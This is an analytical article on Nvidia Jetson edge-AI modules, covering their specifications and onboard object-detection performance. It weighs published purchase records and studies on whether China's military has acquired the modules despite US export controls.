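# Nvidia Jetson modules in Chinese military purchase records

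## What is a Jetson module, and why would an army buy one?

Jetson modules are small, low-power computers that the American chip company Nvidia designs to run artificial intelligence inside drones, robots and cameras. They range from about the size of a credit card to about the size of a palm. Manufacturers build them into machines for factories, farms, hospitals and other places. The modules also appear in the public purchase records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That makes them an awkward case for American export controls, which were written mainly for much larger data-center chips.

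Edge AI is AI that runs on the device itself rather than on a distant server. A Jetson module puts the hardware this requires on one board. In the Orin generation, Nvidia combines a graphics processor (GPU) of up to 2,048 cores with up to 12 ordinary processor cores, memory, power circuitry, two accelerators that run only neural networks, and separate units for video and camera images. The module plugs into a larger "carrier" board, which has the ports for cameras and cables. The buyer can design the carrier board to fit the machine.

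In a drone, the camera sends the module a steady series of frames. For each one, the processor cores resize the image, and the GPU runs it through a neural network whose weights, the numbers fixed in training, are already in the module's memory. The network produces a list of boxes, each with a position in the picture, a label such as "car" and a confidence score. Software discards boxes with low confidence scores and sends the rest by radio to a human operator or directly to the flight controller, which can steer to keep one box in the middle of the frame without a radio link.

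Vandersteegen, Van Beeck and Goedemé (2019), in *Super accurate low latency object detection on a surveillance UAV*, built a detector for this kind of loop at KU Leuven in Belgium. They kept the computation on board because streaming video to a remote computer adds delay and network speed is unpredictable, which makes remote processing a poor basis for steering an aircraft.

In the same project, the detector had to train on more than 120,000 labelled images before it could run on a Jetson. This took up to seven days on four Nvidia V100s, a server GPU of the time. Data-center accelerators like these do the heavy training, and they also run models too large for any small device. An H100, a later chip of the same kind, draws up to 700 watts, costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs a server around it. The Jetson AGX Xavier draws 10 to 30 watts, and in 2022 Nvidia listed it at $899 each for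 orders of a thousand or more. Nvidia launched the older TX2 at $399 each for the same quantity. A small drone can carry and power either module.

### Four generations

The figures below are for the main module of each generation. They come from Nvidia's TX2 page and its data sheets for the AGX Xavier (2019), the AGX Orin and Thor. TOPS means trillions of operations per second on whole numbers, and TFLOPS means the same on decimals.

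| Module | Year | Power draw | Memory | Peak speed | On sale in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TX2 | 2017 | 7.5–15 W | 8 GB | 1.33 TFLOPS (16-bit) | No, ended January 2025 |
| AGX Xavier | 2018 | 10–30 W | 32 GB | 32 TOPS (8-bit) | Closing, last shipments July 2027 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 2022 | 15–60 W | 64 GB | 275 TOPS (8-bit, sparse) | Yes, until January 2032 |
| Thor T5000 | 2025 | 40–130 W | 128 GB | 2,070 TFLOPS (4-bit, sparse) | Yes, until August 2035 |

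The AGX Xavier is leaving the market early. At the start of 2026, Nvidia's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* still listed January 2028 as its end date, but the older type of memory chip it uses then became scarce and expensive. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reported that Connect Tech, which sells boards and systems for the modules, would take final orders for the AGX Xavier on July 1, 2026. Two rugged or compact variants of the TX2 are on the same timetable. The dates for Orin and Thor come from Connect Tech's *Jetson Product Lifecycle*.

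The column of peak speeds is misleading because the figures aren't measured the same way. Nvidia quotes the TX2's speed for 16-bit numbers, the AGX Xavier's and Orin's for 8-bit numbers and Thor's for 4-bit numbers, and a chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones. From Orin onward, the figures also assume a "sparse" network, in which engineers have set half of the weights to zero so that the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the AGX Orin's speed falls from 275 to 138 TOPS, while Thor's is 517 TOPS at 8 bits, based on Nvidia's launch figures. Measured the same way, Thor is a little under four times as fast as Orin, compared with the seven and a half times that Nvidia advertises.

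### A worked example

YOLOv3 is a free object detector from the University of Washington (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018). It looks for objects of every size in a single pass. It lays three grids over an image of 416 by 416 pixels, with 13, 26 and 52 cells to a side, and predicts three boxes for every cell, for a total of 10,647 candidate boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one for the likelihood that it contains an object, and one for each of 80 object classes.

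According to Redmon and Farhadi's project page, *YOLO* (2018), a frame of that size costs 65.86 billion operations. Video at 30 frames a second therefore needs

65.86 billion × 30 ≈ 1.98 trillion operations per second.

The TX2 peaks at 1.33 trillion, so even a perfect program could not get past 20 frames a second. The AGX Xavier has room to spare. Its GPU alone reaches 11 trillion by Nvidia's figures at 16 bits, the same format as the TX2 number, and 22 trillion at 8 bits. (The comparison is fair because both the detector's count and the chip's count treat a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations.)

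Vandersteegen and colleagues timed an adapted YOLOv3 on both modules, which gives measurements to compare with the arithmetic. Their images were about 24% larger, so each frame required roughly 81 billion operations. Running the network straight from the training software, the TX2 took about 330 milliseconds per frame, or three frames a second. After considerable optimization it took 79 milliseconds, or nearly 13 frames a second, which is about three quarters of its theoretical peak. The Xavier took about 12 milliseconds with 8-bit numbers. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would move 1.2 metres while the optimized TX2 processed one image, and 18 centimetres while the Xavier did. These times cover only the neural network, not preparing the image or sorting the boxes, and both modules were on their highest power setting.

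The faster Xavier could also process sharper images. When the KU Leuven group widened the input from 608 to 960 pixels, accuracy on a standard set of drone images rose from 45% to 57%, because objects on the ground look tiny from the air. That version took 26 milliseconds on the Xavier, and the group judged it too demanding to time on the TX2.

A TX2 can still be useful in a drone. A cut-down YOLOv3 needs 5.56 billion operations a frame, so running it at 30 frames a second would take an eighth of the TX2's peak. It is less accurate than the full version, scoring 33.1 instead of 55.3 on COCO, a public collection of labelled test images. *Efficient Object Detection Model for Real-Time UAV Applications* (2019) describes a test in which researchers fixed a TX2 to an ordinary DJI drone and ran their own lighter detector on it. The paper reports 14 frames a second in one passage and 8.6 in another,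 and either is fast enough to follow a car from a hovering drone.

### Why real speed falls below the peak

A peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit on the chip has a number to work on at every tick of the clock. In practice the numbers have to arrive from memory first, and on a Jetson, as *Pagoda* (2025) explains, the processor cores and the GPU share the same memory. A rough rule, the "roofline" model, gives the least time a step can take as the larger of two quantities:

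- operations ÷ peak speed
- bytes to fetch ÷ memory bandwidth

On the TX2, YOLOv3's arithmetic takes at least 50 milliseconds, while reading its weights (about 118 megabytes at 16 bits) takes about 2. Language models are different because they read nearly all their weights to produce each small piece of text and do little arithmetic with them. Thor's memory is a third faster than the AGX Orin's, and in Nvidia's own tests Thor ran the language model Llama 3.1 8B a third faster. Thor's much larger gain in peak arithmetic speed seems not to have helped with that model, although some larger models ran nearly five times as fast.

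Inefficient software also wastes speed. A network consists of many small steps, and a naive program writes the result of each one to memory and reads it back for the next. Much of the KU Leuven group's gain came from fusing such steps and using shorter numbers. The problem persists on newer hardware. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, tested 18 models on Thor that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Even after optimization, the stages that process images and long inputs reached only 6–42% of what the hardware allows, largely because nobody had fused their steps. In one model, the GPU work shrank so much that preparing the images on the ordinary processor cores grew from 12% to 39% of the total time.

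A drone's battery also limits how much power its computer can use. The AGX Xavier reaches full speed at 30 watts. A designer can set it to 10 watts to keep the drone in the air longer, but the computer then runs more slowly.

### What the PLA might want with it

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) studied PLA purchase records from 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They judged that the PLA may adopt edge AI to compensate for vulnerabilities in its own networks. If a drone depends on a server to recognize vehicles, an enemy can disable that ability by jamming the radio link, but jamming does not affect recognition that runs on board.

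The drone may still lose contact with its operator, and it may lose satellite navigation. A module can help with the second problem by estimating the drone's position from its cameras and other sensors. Nvidia promotes this for robots that work indoors, where GPS does not reach. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe another emerging use of edge AI, which is diagnosing faults on board underwater vehicles and satellites that are hard to reach for repairs. Still, "may adopt" is a forecast about Chinese military planning and doesn't show that a Jetson has worked in a jammed drone.

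All these abilities are just as useful to civilians. Nvidia markets the TX2 for factory robots, commercial drones and portable medical equipment, and the AGX Xavier data sheet lists agriculture, logistics and retail. Nvidia's *Back to School* offers developer kits to students for coursework and laboratory projects. A military academy that buys ten modules could be working on an attack drone, but it could also be teaching a robotics course or automating a storeroom. The software doesn't reveal the purpose either. Redmon and Farhadi acknowledged funding from the US Office of Naval Research and Google, and ended their paper with a worry about what armies would do with object detectors, but they also noted that people use computer vision to count zebras in a national park. A purchase alone doesn't show that a module is for a weapon, so an analyst also needs to know who bought it and for what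 project.

The type of notice also affects how much a record can establish. A request notice is an inquiry, a technical requirement or a call for bids, and it is evidence of what a unit wants. If it names an AGX Xavier, somebody in that unit thought the module suited the job, but it is possible that no supplier came forward. An award notice names the company that won the contract, and often the price. It is evidence of a purchase, but not of delivery or use: Fedasiuk and colleagues write that the PLA "ostensibly received" what it had ordered. Plans also change, and 2,845 of the 66,207 notices in their collection are modifications or annulments. PLA contract notices give very little technical detail, so an award for a finished drone may not mention the computer inside it, and a count of awards that mention Jetson by name will miss such cases.

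## What do the 2020 purchase records show?

Very few Jetson modules appear by name in what CSET has published about the 2020 records. People usually credit Fedasiuk and colleagues with finding that Chinese military buyers ordered the TX2 and the AGX Xavier that year, but the main text and appendices of their 2021 report mention neither module. They write only that PLA units and state-owned defense companies buy systems with Nvidia and Xilinx processors inside, and sometimes buy the processors themselves through intermediaries. (Xilinx, now part of AMD, is another American chip designer. An intermediary is a company that buys foreign components and resells them to military buyers.)

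The TX2 does appear in an endnote. In November 2020, a unit of the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare, ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from a company called Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. In July 2021, the CSET team saw an Nvidia-branded Jetson TX2 on the company's web page for a different product, which recognizes images. That product seems to run on a TX2, but this falls well short of showing that the PLA bought one. The company also uses Nvidia's Tesla P40, a server GPU that would be a more natural choice for processing documents.

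The evidence for the AGX Xavier is weaker still, because CSET's summaries of its later work on chips don't name the module either. The claim needs a purchase notice to support it.

One contract seems to involve an older Jetson model. It comes from a second study of the 2020 records, CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), in which Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu looked for chips instead of AI systems. The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022), a news article about the study, reports that Beijing Hengsheng Technology won a contract in August 2020 for two kinds of processor, Nvidia's TX1 and Xilinx's Virtex-7. The customer was a subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets, satellites and missiles.

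| | TX1 contract | TX2 on a supplier's website |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | CASC subsidiary, name not reported | No sale known |
| Supplier | Beijing Hengsheng Technology | Nanjing Glaucus-Tech |
| Model | "Nvidia TX1", with Xilinx Virtex-7 | Jetson TX2 |
| Quantity | Not reported | No sale known |
| Date | August 2020 | Page viewed July 2021 |
| Price | Not reported | No sale known |
| Stated use | Not reported | Image recognition |

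The model name "TX1" is also ambiguous. It could mean the Jetson TX1, the module that preceded the TX2, or the Tegra X1, the chip inside that module, which Nvidia also sold for game consoles and other devices. The module is more likely, because a reseller can get one off the shelf, while a bare chip is of little use until somebody designs a board around it.

The buyer was also a company, not an army unit. CASC builds missiles and military drones, but also civilian satellites and launch rockets. The Virtex-7 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after purchase. Engineers often use FPGAs to process raw signals from a radar or camera. An FPGA feeding data to a TX1 would be equally plausible on a drone or a laboratory bench.

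### How the 2021 report found its contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues were looking for AI systems, which limited what they could learn about components. Their 66,207 notices date from March 30 to December 1, 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced awards, and 18,354 of those awards were public and included details such as the buyer, budget and winner.

The PLA's five service branches made only 3,726 of the public awards, and defense companies, military academies, research institutes and regional commands made the rest. According to the notes to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, official procurement records treat state-owned defense companies as extensions of the PLA, so a CASC subsidiary's order for TX1s counts as a PLA purchase.

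The public awards range from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete CH-4 combat drones. The cheapest AI-related contract with a listed price was $1,300 for an alarm system, about the price of three TX2s at Nvidia's bulk rate. A small order of modules was therefore not too small to publish.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. About a quarter of all the notices are marked "confidential" (14,024) or "secret" (2,270), and for these CSET had little more than a title. Among award notices the share is about 12%. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. Anyone can buy a Jetson, but a missile or drone that contains one may well be secret, and the order for its parts could then carry the same marking.

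The team searched the contract names of the 18,354 public awards for 14 terms: algorithm, automatic, autonomous, autonomy, intelligent, human-machine, unmanned, prediction, artificial intelligence, computer vision, robot, intelligence, learning, and the English abbreviation "AI". This gave 523 contracts. They then checked the matches by hand and removed 180, such as automatic drilling equipment and military education projects that matched only because of the word "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards.

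None of the 14 terms is the name of a chip or a chip company, so a contract titled "Jetson modules for an unmanned vehicle" would have come up only because of the word "unmanned". The search would have missed a contract titled "embedded computing boards", even if the notice listed AGX Xaviers.

CSET has released the text of the 343 notices, so a reader can search them for a module by name. Searching the original Chinese is safer because CSET warns that its machine translation handles product names badly. The PLA also replaced parts of some notices with strings of X's. A search that found nothing would rule out Jetson only in those 343 awards, leaving about 18,000 other public ones unchecked.

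### Where a module could be hiding

The largest group of AI contracts, 121 of the 343, concerned autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, and 14 were for automatic target recognition. The sorting is rough. When the team had Elicit, an AI research assistant, label the same contracts, its labels matched the team's only half the time, and 62% of the time after the team revised some of its own.

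A Jetson would be most useful in these purchases but also hardest to detect. In June 2020 the navy ordered "UAVs and supporting equipment" from Shandong Hie-Tech. The company advertises drone software that locks onto a moving vehicle and picks it up again after it has passed behind cover, which it credits to an unnamed "AI chip". The chip may or may not be a Jetson, and nobody has shown that the navy's drones came with this software.

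In September 2020, the air force paid a company called ChunYi UAV to lease and operate some of its autonomous aircraft, so the air force did not need to buy whatever computers they carried.

The 121 contracts also can't be counted as 121 orders for machines with a neural network on board. Nearly all of them use the word "intelligent", but Fedasiuk and colleagues say they can't tell what this intelligence consists of, or whether it involves machine learning at all. They also had difficulty distinguishing aircraft that fly themselves from ones flown by remote control. Some of the contracts were for parts of a larger system, such as collision-avoidance sensors and communications equipment for swarms. An ordinary microcontroller could be enough for some of this work.

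Prices don't help much either. Only 205 of the 343 notices give one, and the average is about $240,000, which could cover hundreds of modules or a single piece of custom software. The price of a complete system also doesn't show what its parts cost.

### The search for chips

Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that computing hardware was not the original focus of their 2021 analysis. *Silicon Twist* examined it directly. According to Zafar in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, the researchers searched equipment contracts from the same months for words such as "processor" and "GPU", then selected those that explicitly mentioned GPUs, FPGAs or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one particular job.

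| Step | 2021 report | *Silicon Twist* |
|---|---|---|
| Notices collected | 66,207 | 66,321 |
| Equipment awards | 21,086 | 21,088 |
| Keyword matches | 523 | 323 |
| Contracts kept | 343 related to AI | 24 for AI chips |

The small differences in the first two rows suggest that both studies used nearly the same collection. The 24 chip contracts came from a new search, so they might not be among the 343 AI contracts, and a search of CSET's released file could miss all of them.

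The 24 contracts yielded 97 individual chips. CSET found that four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of them. Most of the purchases were for GPUs. The total is probably higher than 97, because according to Zafar only 11 of the contracts gave details such as the product and the number of units, and the other 13 presumably included chips that could not be counted.

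Ninety-seven chips is also a tiny number. Even at $10,000 apiece, they would cost less than $1 million. The Epoch Times, citing the same study, puts China's total AI chip purchases in 2021 at between $2.5 billion and $5 billion. The records are good evidence that such purchases happen, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many chips the Chinese military has.

These figures aren't enough to calculate what share of the 97 were Jetson modules, because CSET's summaries don't break the total down by model and The Epoch Times gives no quantity for the TX1. The Hengsheng contract seems likely to be one of the 24. If it is, at least one of those contracts involved a TX1, which could mean one unit or several dozen.

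CSET was mainly interested in chips for *training* AI systems, and Jetsons are not designed for that. CSET also wrote that only cutting-edge chips are suitable for training and running the most advanced networks, and that people generally took "cutting-edge" to mean the "12 nanometre node" or below. (A node is a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) The TX1's chip is a 20-nanometre design and the Virtex-7 a 28-nanometre one, so neither would qualify. Either the count of 97 used a looser standard or it did not include the TX1s. An AGX Xavier, at 12 nanometres, would just have qualified.

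CSET searched for products from HiSilicon (Huawei's chip business), Sugon, Sunway, Hygon and Phytium, and found no orders for high-end AI chips designed in China. This is striking given how much the Chinese government was spending on its own chip industry, and it supports CSET's view that the PLA depended on American designs at the time. But the search could only find chips named in public contracts. The PLA could have kept orders for domestic chips quiet by putting them in the classified notices, and the records would not show a Chinese chip inside a finished product, just as they would not show a Jetson inside one.

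The 2021 report contains a hint that domestic hardware was at least under development. Its examples of AI contracts include a tender for an "intelligent co-processor accelerator card" and for testing on the Shenwei platform. Shenwei is the Chinese name for Sunway, one of the five designers on CSET's list. The tender doesn't contradict the finding, since it covers making and testing a card, not the purchase of a Sunway AI chip. But the tender makes it harder to conclude that Chinese military buyers had no interest in local alternatives in 2020.

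### Who sold the chips

In each case that CSET examined, a Chinese intermediary won the contract for American-designed chips. Typically, Nvidia would design the chip, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea would make it, a distributor would bring it to China, and an intermediary would offer it to a military buyer. The award notice documents only the last sale. CSET notes that the American designer may not know where the chip ends up.

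CSET identified seven such intermediaries. The best documented is Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that won a contract in April 2020 to supply the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences with Nvidia Titan V cards, which are desktop GPUs rather than Jetson modules. The Epoch Times reports that Nvidia's website listed Sitonholy as a partner, and that the company described itself as an authorized distributor whose customers included 80% of the Chinese universities working on AI. A distributor like this could sell the same product to both universities and military academies.

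Beijing Hengsheng, the TX1 supplier, looks more suspicious. Dozens of other technology consulting firms in Beijing share the two email addresses in its public financial records, and CSET suggests that Hengsheng is a front company. That may be right, but the evidence is thin, because the firms would also share addresses if they used the same agent to file their paperwork.

These cases prove only that intermediaries won the contracts. CSET's one-page summary of *Silicon Twist* overstates them as proof that the Chinese military gets American chips through intermediaries. According to Zafar, the full study says there is no way to determine whether the chips reached the PLA, although the suppliers were capable of delivering them. Delivery is still the most likely outcome for an ordinary commercial product that a distributor had in stock.

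None of the seven companies was on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organizations that need a licence to receive American goods, or on its list of military end users. Similarly, only 22 of the 273 suppliers (8%) named in the 2021 report's 343 contracts were on US export-control or sanctions lists.

The 8% figure covers suppliers of all sorts of AI-related equipment, including software firms and universities, and combines three U.S. lists with different effects. It doesn't measure how many chip dealers the United States had blocked, though people often quote it that way. The Entity List restricts what a company can buy. A Treasury Department list restricts Americans from investing in certain Chinese military companies, and a Defense Department list mainly informs the public about companies with possible military ties. A supplier only on the Treasury list could still order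 a Jetson, so the share of suppliers on the Entity List itself may have been lower than 8%, although the report also marks companies whose parent was on a list.

The result for the seven chip sellers adds less than it seems to. If every supplier had an 8% chance of being on a list, the chance that none of seven would be is

0.92⁷ ≈ 0.56.

So all seven would more likely than not be absent from the lists, even if chip dealers were no better than anyone else at avoiding them.

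The figure is low partly because there were many suppliers and many of them were new. Private companies made up 61% of the 273 suppliers, and two-thirds of those companies had started in 2010 or later. Most had fewer than 50 employees. Most suppliers won just one AI contract during the period, and none won more than four.

Some suppliers specialized in importing. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was not on any of the US lists, won a contract in August 2020 to supply "intelligent sensor equipment" to CASC. A Chinese business directory describes the company as a distributor of foreign measuring instruments, mainly from American and Japanese companies. The sensors may therefore have been foreign, but Fedasiuk and colleagues don't identify their make.

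A Jetson could also reach the PLA without a chip intermediary. CSET notes that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which buy American chips for their own work. In July 2020, for example, the Naval Aviation University hired Harbin Engineering University to supply a deep learning system that detects targets at sea. If a university laboratory builds such a system around a Jetson it already owns, the military's purchase record will list the university and the finished system, and the module will have entered the country as ordinary laboratory equipment.

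## Have the purchases continued since 2020?

Chinese military buyers have kept asking for Nvidia hardware since 2020, but the published evidence about Jetson modules is a single request, which the PLA later withdrew. Business Insider found it in a 2025 review of the PLA's procurement portal, the official website where units post requests and local contractors bid. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which summarizes that review, reports that the notice asked for a Jetson module for a 33-pound (15-kilogram) robot dog in a pilot project. Neowin doesn't name the unit or the module version, or explain the withdrawal.

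Unlike the TX1 contract of 2020, this notice connects a Jetson to a particular machine. The module is also a sensible technical choice for a small, battery-powered robot. But the PLA may have withdrawn the request because nobody bid, the money went elsewhere or the unit found a module some other way. The unit would have ended up with a Jetson only in the last case.

The other requests in the review were for much larger hardware. Three notices were for at least eight H20s, a data-center chip, for a system that could run the largest version of the language model DeepSeek-R1. Another was for four RTX 6000 graphics cards to use in an "intelligent decision-making" system, and others were for H100s, to be delivered in their original packaging.

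### What the larger studies counted

CSET has returned to the PLA's records several times. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines suppliers, not components, using 2,857 notices of AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful organizations were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense industry. One of the leading companies was CASC, whose subsidiary ordered the TX1s in 2020.

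*China's Military AI Wish List*, which CSET published in February 2026, examines thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. CSET's short description of the study doesn't mention chips.

That April, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick gave more detail about hardware in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They write that the PLA published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. A July 2024 request for supercomputer time required the supplier to offer V100s or A100s. All the chips they name are data-center accelerators. They say the PLA also requested chips that are not under export controls, which could include Jetsons, but they give no examples.

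WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. This is the study people are most likely to mistake for evidence about Jetsons. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies made 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for the A100 or A800, which leaves more than 270 for other models. WireScreen's own summary, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), also names the H100 and H800 but gives no full breakdown. Neither account mentions Jetson. A few of the remaining requests could be for Jetsons, but probably not many, because Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes the records as relating to high-end chips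 and computing.

Costello's title also claims more than the records show. According to The Wire China, the records don't indicate whether the controlled chips ever reached the military.

The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from the research group C4ADS counts at least 56 restricted American-designed chips that universities and research institutes bought for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), based on Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips cost about $30,000 each on average, far more than any Jetson. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported a purchase in October 2026 by a university with deep ties to the PLA. This is good evidence that demand for Nvidia's products has lasted, but the H200 is also a data-center chip rather than a Jetson module.

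A module costing a few hundred dollars is easy to miss in records like these. C4ADS found that buyers often hide restricted chips in large orders with many products and vendors. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 construction contract that required the builder to deliver, among other things, four Nvidia workstations.

### Robots and drones that may contain a Jetson

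The PLA could also get Jetsons by buying machines that already contain them. McFaul and Bresnick mention requests for DJI drones and for robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree. They don't name the models, which matters because Unitree's robots differ a lot in price and equipment.

China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) describes a version of Unitree's H2 humanoid that contains a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newest module. The two companies are selling it to researchers at institutions such as Stanford. The PLA may also be interested in humanoids, because *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026) reports on Chinese preparations to use them in combat. But no published notice shows a PLA unit ordering an H2.

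The AS2-W, a Unitree "robot wolf" with wheels on its four legs, is closer to a military case. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, calls it Nvidia-powered and reports that an armed version had appeared in joint military drills a few weeks earlier. Because the robot runs on batteries, its Nvidia computer is most likely a Jetson. But the armed version might have used a different computer, and its appearance in a drill doesn't show who bought it.

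Unitree's cheapest robot dogs sell for less than $3,000. In early 2026, the electronics distributor RS was selling an AGX Orin developer kit, which is the module on a ready-made carrier board, to customers in China for about 17,000 yuan, or $2,500 (*NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin 64GB 开发套件*). A $3,000 robot is therefore very unlikely to contain Nvidia's top Orin module, but it could have a smaller Jetson or another company's chip. DJI's drones may not contain a Jetson either, so it would be a mistake to count every DJI or Unitree order as a Jetson purchase.

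The PLA has used Unitree robots, although Unitree says it doesn't sell to China's military. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, describes state television footage from May 2024 of Unitree B1s in exercises with Cambodia, and a PLA video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 fires a rifle mounted on its back. Kharon couldn't establish how the PLA got the robots. One possible route is through universities, which account for a significant share of Unitree's Chinese sales. At least eight of its university customers hold licences for classified defense work. One of them, the North University of China, said in December 2022 that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

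Observers disagree about how much these robots matter. Analysts who spoke to Kharon thought robot dogs would be of limited use in battle for now. In *China's War Wolves*, Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) argue that the robots are more than propaganda props and are an example of how China turns commercial technology into combat power. Both could be right, since using robots that are poor weapons today may still help an army learn to use better ones.

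CSET's newest study, Sam Bresnick's *The PLA's Push for Military Robotics*, should be the best place to look for Jetsons in machines. It examines more than 2,000 robotics requests that the PLA published between October 2022 and December 2025, according to a short Italian summary, Zazoom's *Cani robot laser e satelliti catturati Cosa cerca la Pla dalla robotica* (2026). The summary doesn't discuss the robots' computers, but the requests themselves might. A unit whose engineers plan to write their own software for a research robot may specify its onboard computer, as the unit in the Business Insider case did.

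### Are the quantities too small to matter?

Nvidia has responded to these findings by arguing that the numbers are trivial. The company told Business Insider that buying "a handful of older products" to test American competition posed no security concern. In a later statement to The Wire China, it dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China had more than enough chips of its own.

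This is partly true of data-center chips. If it takes eight H20s to run one large language model, 40 can run five copies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, and 40 is less than 0.03% of that. But a single PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, so "a few dozen" seems to understate how many chips the PLA wanted, regardless of how many it received.

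The argument is much weaker for Jetsons, because one module is enough for one machine. Forty modules could equip 40 robot dogs or 40 drones. The 11.9 million yuan that Chinese universities and institutes spent on 56 restricted chips in the C4ADS study would buy about

11,942,350 ÷ 16,979 ≈ 703

At RS's single-unit price, that sum would buy enough AGX Orin developer kits to put a capable computer in 700 drones. It is a trivial amount in the data-center business.

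A case from Russia suggests that this concern is realistic. In August 2026, Ukraine reported finding a Jetson in an S-71 "Monochrome", a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) identifies it as an Orin module. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) says only that its presence "may indicate" the use of AI. The case shows that a weapon can need just one module, but finding it in the wreckage doesn't establish what it did in flight, and the case isn't evidence about Chinese missiles.

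Nvidia also told Business Insider that restricted products would be useless to a military without support, software and maintenance. Because a computer in a missile only has to work once, this argument is less convincing there than for a server that has to run for years, where it is reasonable.

The published record after 2020 contains one request for a Jetson, so Nvidia could fairly say that nobody has documented 700 modules, or even 40. But small numbers alone don't mean that Jetson purchases are harmless.

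### Signs of a move to Chinese chips

In 2020, CSET found no PLA orders for high-end Chinese AI chips, but that seems to have changed. In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, which TechCentral carried as *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The review found that PLA-affiliated organizations were seeking and using Huawei chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, had described a broader shift to Chinese hardware, but Reuters couldn't independently confirm the shift.

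McFaul and Bresnick likewise found that many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology, although they give no percentage and don't say whether this applies to the computers in drones and robots. They also quote Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but some units requested H100s and H20s in 2025.

A requirement to buy Chinese products also does not always keep out American hardware. Costello reports that procurement records often disguised American accelerators inside "domestic" servers. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes an award that the center, which is civilian but on the Entity List, published in June 2026 for "RTX5090" graphics cards and "DGXSPark" desktop computers. Both are Nvidia products, but the notice gave their brand as "Yixin", which belongs to the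 Chinese supplier, and their quantity as "one batch". If a PLA notice described a Jetson this way and left out the model name, no keyword search would find it.

Chinese chips could replace Jetsons sooner than they replace data-center accelerators. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the PLA still wants advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese ones lag behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). But a drone needs less computing power than a data center, since even the old TX2 was fast enough to follow a car. Engineers who built their software around Nvidia's chips would still have to adapt it.

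The published studies and news reports don't cite any PLA notice that names Orin or Thor. This is weak evidence that the PLA has moved away from Jetsons. Anyone in China could order an AGX Orin kit from RS's website, and a laboratory that needs only one or two might never publish a tender.

### Is there a trend?

The studies since 2020 cover different kinds of notices and different kinds of goods, so their totals don't form a series.

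| Study | Period | Records | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's 2021 report | March–December 2020 | 343 awards | AI-related contracts |
| CSET on suppliers | 2023–2024 | 2,857 awards | AI-related contracts |
| CSET on robotics | October 2022–December 2025 | Over 2,000 requests | Robots |
| WireScreen | 2019–2025 | Over 3,800 procurement records | High-end chips and computing |

The first two rows, which are the most alike, average about 43 AI awards a month in 2020 and 119 a month in 2023 and 2024. Some of that increase is probably real, because AI was getting much more attention by then, but CSET may also have searched more broadly the second time. Even if AI contracts did triple, the PLA wasn't necessarily buying three times as many Jetsons.

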